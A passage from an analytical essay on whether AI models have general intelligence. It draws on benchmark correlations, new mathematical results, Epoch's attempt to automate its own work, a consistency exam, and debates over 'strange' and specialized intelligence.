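That is a very high correlation, although in this example learning more law would not make a model better at physics. Training on nearly everything works a little like this, because a developer who doubles the amount of text adds more law, physics and cookery at once. Later models have usually been trained on more of all three.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a general factor if each test draws on many small, independent abilities. If every test uses a random half of these abilities, two tests will share about a quarter of all the abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

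Developers and testers also tend to choose the same fields. GDPx, a benchmark with 206 tasks from 11 domains, includes chip design, finance and law but deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose the domains where AI will have the most impact. Developers have a strong reason to buy training data for the same domains. A model can therefore lead in many domains partly because few people write tests for the others. Even within the 11 GDPx domains, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

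We would expect the correlation if models had a general ability, but also if they had separate skills and some models were trained more than others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare models with about the same total training and see whether extra training in one subject improves performance in the others.

### New results in several fields

New mathematics is better evidence of generality, because no training data contained the answers. Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention two more results from 2026: a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable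 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Mathematicians spend years specializing, and hardly any of them could contribute to all of these fields. A system that can contribute to all of them has a broader ability than skill at one kind of problem. If it also finds things in each field that no expert there had found, it would be strange to call its ability a sum of narrow advantages.

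But for a developer, the fields have a lot in common. Work in all of them is done in text and symbols, a program can often check the answer, and a model can make as many attempts as its developer can afford. Practice at writing proofs in number theory probably helps with proofs in algebra. The results are therefore strong evidence that ability transfers within mathematics and closely related fields, but weaker evidence about work where nobody can check an answer quickly.

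### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

The two models that lead Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among the six that fell short of its standard for employees in Hong's November trial. An earlier round in October, with older models, shows roughly what the standard requires. Epoch chose 11 tasks from its regular work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and study design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

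In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could have handed over the task only if they had met 100%. It would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones.

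The models did best when the task was well defined, as in coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but its chart was so crowded that readers would have struggled to find the point. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, a mistake that an employer would expect a careful researcher to catch.

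Epoch's results understate what the models can do, because the list of tasks changes. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task after Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If every task is removed once a model masters it, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Models also still make mistakes on questions much simpler than research. Kelly and colleagues, all at Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one of several models from the first half of 2026 had failed it, then tested 18 models, most of them newer.

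To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would succeed if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times, for 16 answers in all.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| One answer to one question is right | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of the 16 answers is right | 100% |
| All 16 answers are right | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

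If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶ = 0.61). The real figure is much higher because a leading model's mistakes cluster in a few groups.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, though only 58% of the questions included a picture. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less on questions with pictures than on text questions. That makes sense if the model has misread the picture, since a model that sees only three of four mugs will still miscount them after reasoning for longer.

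People did not find the exam trivial, despite its title. Four people answered the first question in each group with only pen and paper, usually in about a minute, and averaged 90.8% correct. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that more than one of the four got wrong. The best models therefore did better than the people on a single try. The people did not answer each question 16 times, so we don't know whether a person would be more consistent than a model. The exam does show that the models' mistakes are unlike ours, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

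### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect this kind of unevenness. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and "strange" if it combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a strange intelligence is above or below the human level, because it can't be ranked on a single scale.

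Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by success at many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to list the goals and environments and decide how much each one counts. Different choices can be about equally reasonable and will give different results. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in design, while another scores 75 and 80. The second is ahead by 77.5 to 75 if both subjects count equally, but the first is ahead by 80 to 76.7 if mathematics counts double.

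We cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, so humans too would rank low if tasks like these counted for much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that an IQ test at best indicates wider abilities in one species, so a high score from a machine does not mean the same thing. A silly mistake is also not enough to show that a machine lacks great general intelligence.

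Their argument works best when each side is better at some tasks. If one system beat another at every task, it would come out ahead under any weighting. Epoch's tests show that models don't yet lead people on every task, but the number of tasks on which people are ahead has been shrinking. An arbitrary scale can also be useful. Economists have no uniquely correct way to weight bread and rent in a price index, but they can still use the index to track whether prices are rising.

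A more serious weakness is that "strange intelligence" predicts uneven results but not where the weak spots will be, so almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it. The advice to test each task separately is sound, but it gives employers only limited help in deciding which tasks to hand over.

### Speed of adaptation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper co-authored by Yann LeCun, proposes giving up generality as a goal. It argues that people aren't general either, and that we think we are because we don't notice the tasks we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that beat him are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

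Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses being general with being good at everything. They argue that a brain is general if it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Each side is right under its own definition, but for a person choosing a career or a company choosing a model, the practical question is what can be learned in the time available.

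The paper's alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", would learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and would also do useful things people can't. Measuring how fast a system learns a new task is more practical than testing whether it can already do everything, which would take an endless list of tests.

Sutskever similarly told Patel that by the usual definition a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job instead. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Most current models, by contrast, have enormous knowledge from the start but frozen weights, so whatever they learn during a job has to fit in their working text or in files.

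The paper is less convincing when it argues that specialized systems will win. It says that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, because energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But people care about only some of the possible tasks, and many of those require the same skills. Nearly all office work requires reading, and much of it requires arithmetic and planning, so a system that learns these skills once can use them in many tasks. The success of general-purpose models in mathematics suggests that sharing skills across tasks can improve performance more than specializing does. Measuring how fast a system adapts also doesn't avoid Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem, because someone still has to choose which new tasks to time.

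### Is enough coverage as good as generality?

Many users will not care how a model became good at their work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI for his purposes as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition is about what a model can do, so a model could meet it through many separate skills or through a general ability.

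Patel gave a reason to expect the range of tasks that AI covers to grow quickly. If copies of one model learn different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learn, the result could in effect be superintelligent without improving how it learns. On this view, whether the model is "really" general stops mattering once its developers have covered nearly everything that people want done.

How much coverage this takes depends on how jobs are put together. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one failed step ruins it. A model succeeds at 99% of the steps that resemble its training and at 30% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them:

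| Share of steps that resemble the training | Success at one step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.6% | 40% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 81% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 82% |

At 99.9% reliability per step, better generalization would hardly make a difference, so the distinction doesn't matter in practice. At 95%, the model does very well on a test of single steps but fails most whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) give a similar warning. They reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean a model could take over a profession.

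The range of tasks a system was trained on also goes out of date. A new law, a new disease or a competitor's new product creates tasks that were in no system's training data, and a developer has to notice the gap before filling it. Researchers deal with such tasks all the time, so the distinction between broad training and general intelligence will matter to them for longer than it will to people who process standard insurance claims.

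### Tests in fields with little data

The best test of general ability is a field in which developers could not have given a model much practice, because there is little written material and no quick way to score an attempt. Examples include repairing an unusual make of loom and running a small local charity. If a model does well in such a field after a little instruction, its ability must have come largely from outside that field.

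Measuring how fast a model improves would be better than relying on a single score, because the model may already know more about looms than the testers realize. Testers could give two models the same 20 worked cases and test them before and after. If one goes from 30% to 70% and the other from 30% to 40%, the first has learned more from the same experience. To find out whether broad training is the reason, a developer could train two models with the same amount of data and computation, one on many fields and one on a few, and leave the test field out of both. The broadly trained model should learn the new field faster if broad training creates general ability. If it creates only a collection of skills, breadth should make little difference except where the new field overlaps with an old one.

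Repeating this in many unrelated fields would also test Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view. If the same model learned fastest in nearly every field, one scale would describe these systems quite well, however arbitrary its weights. If the order changed from field to field, a ranking would be of very little use. Researchers could run these experiments on small models, but only the large developers can afford to run them at the scale of Fable or Astra, and a large model might transfer what it has learned even if a small one doesn't.

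Slow feedback also makes testing harder. It may take years to learn whether a model's advice on teaching reading was right, and by then the model will be obsolete. Testers could instead use private records of past decisions whose results they already know. For example, a school district could show a model what teachers knew about each pupil ten years ago, ask which pupils needed extra help, and compare its answers with the teachers' choices and with how the pupils later did.
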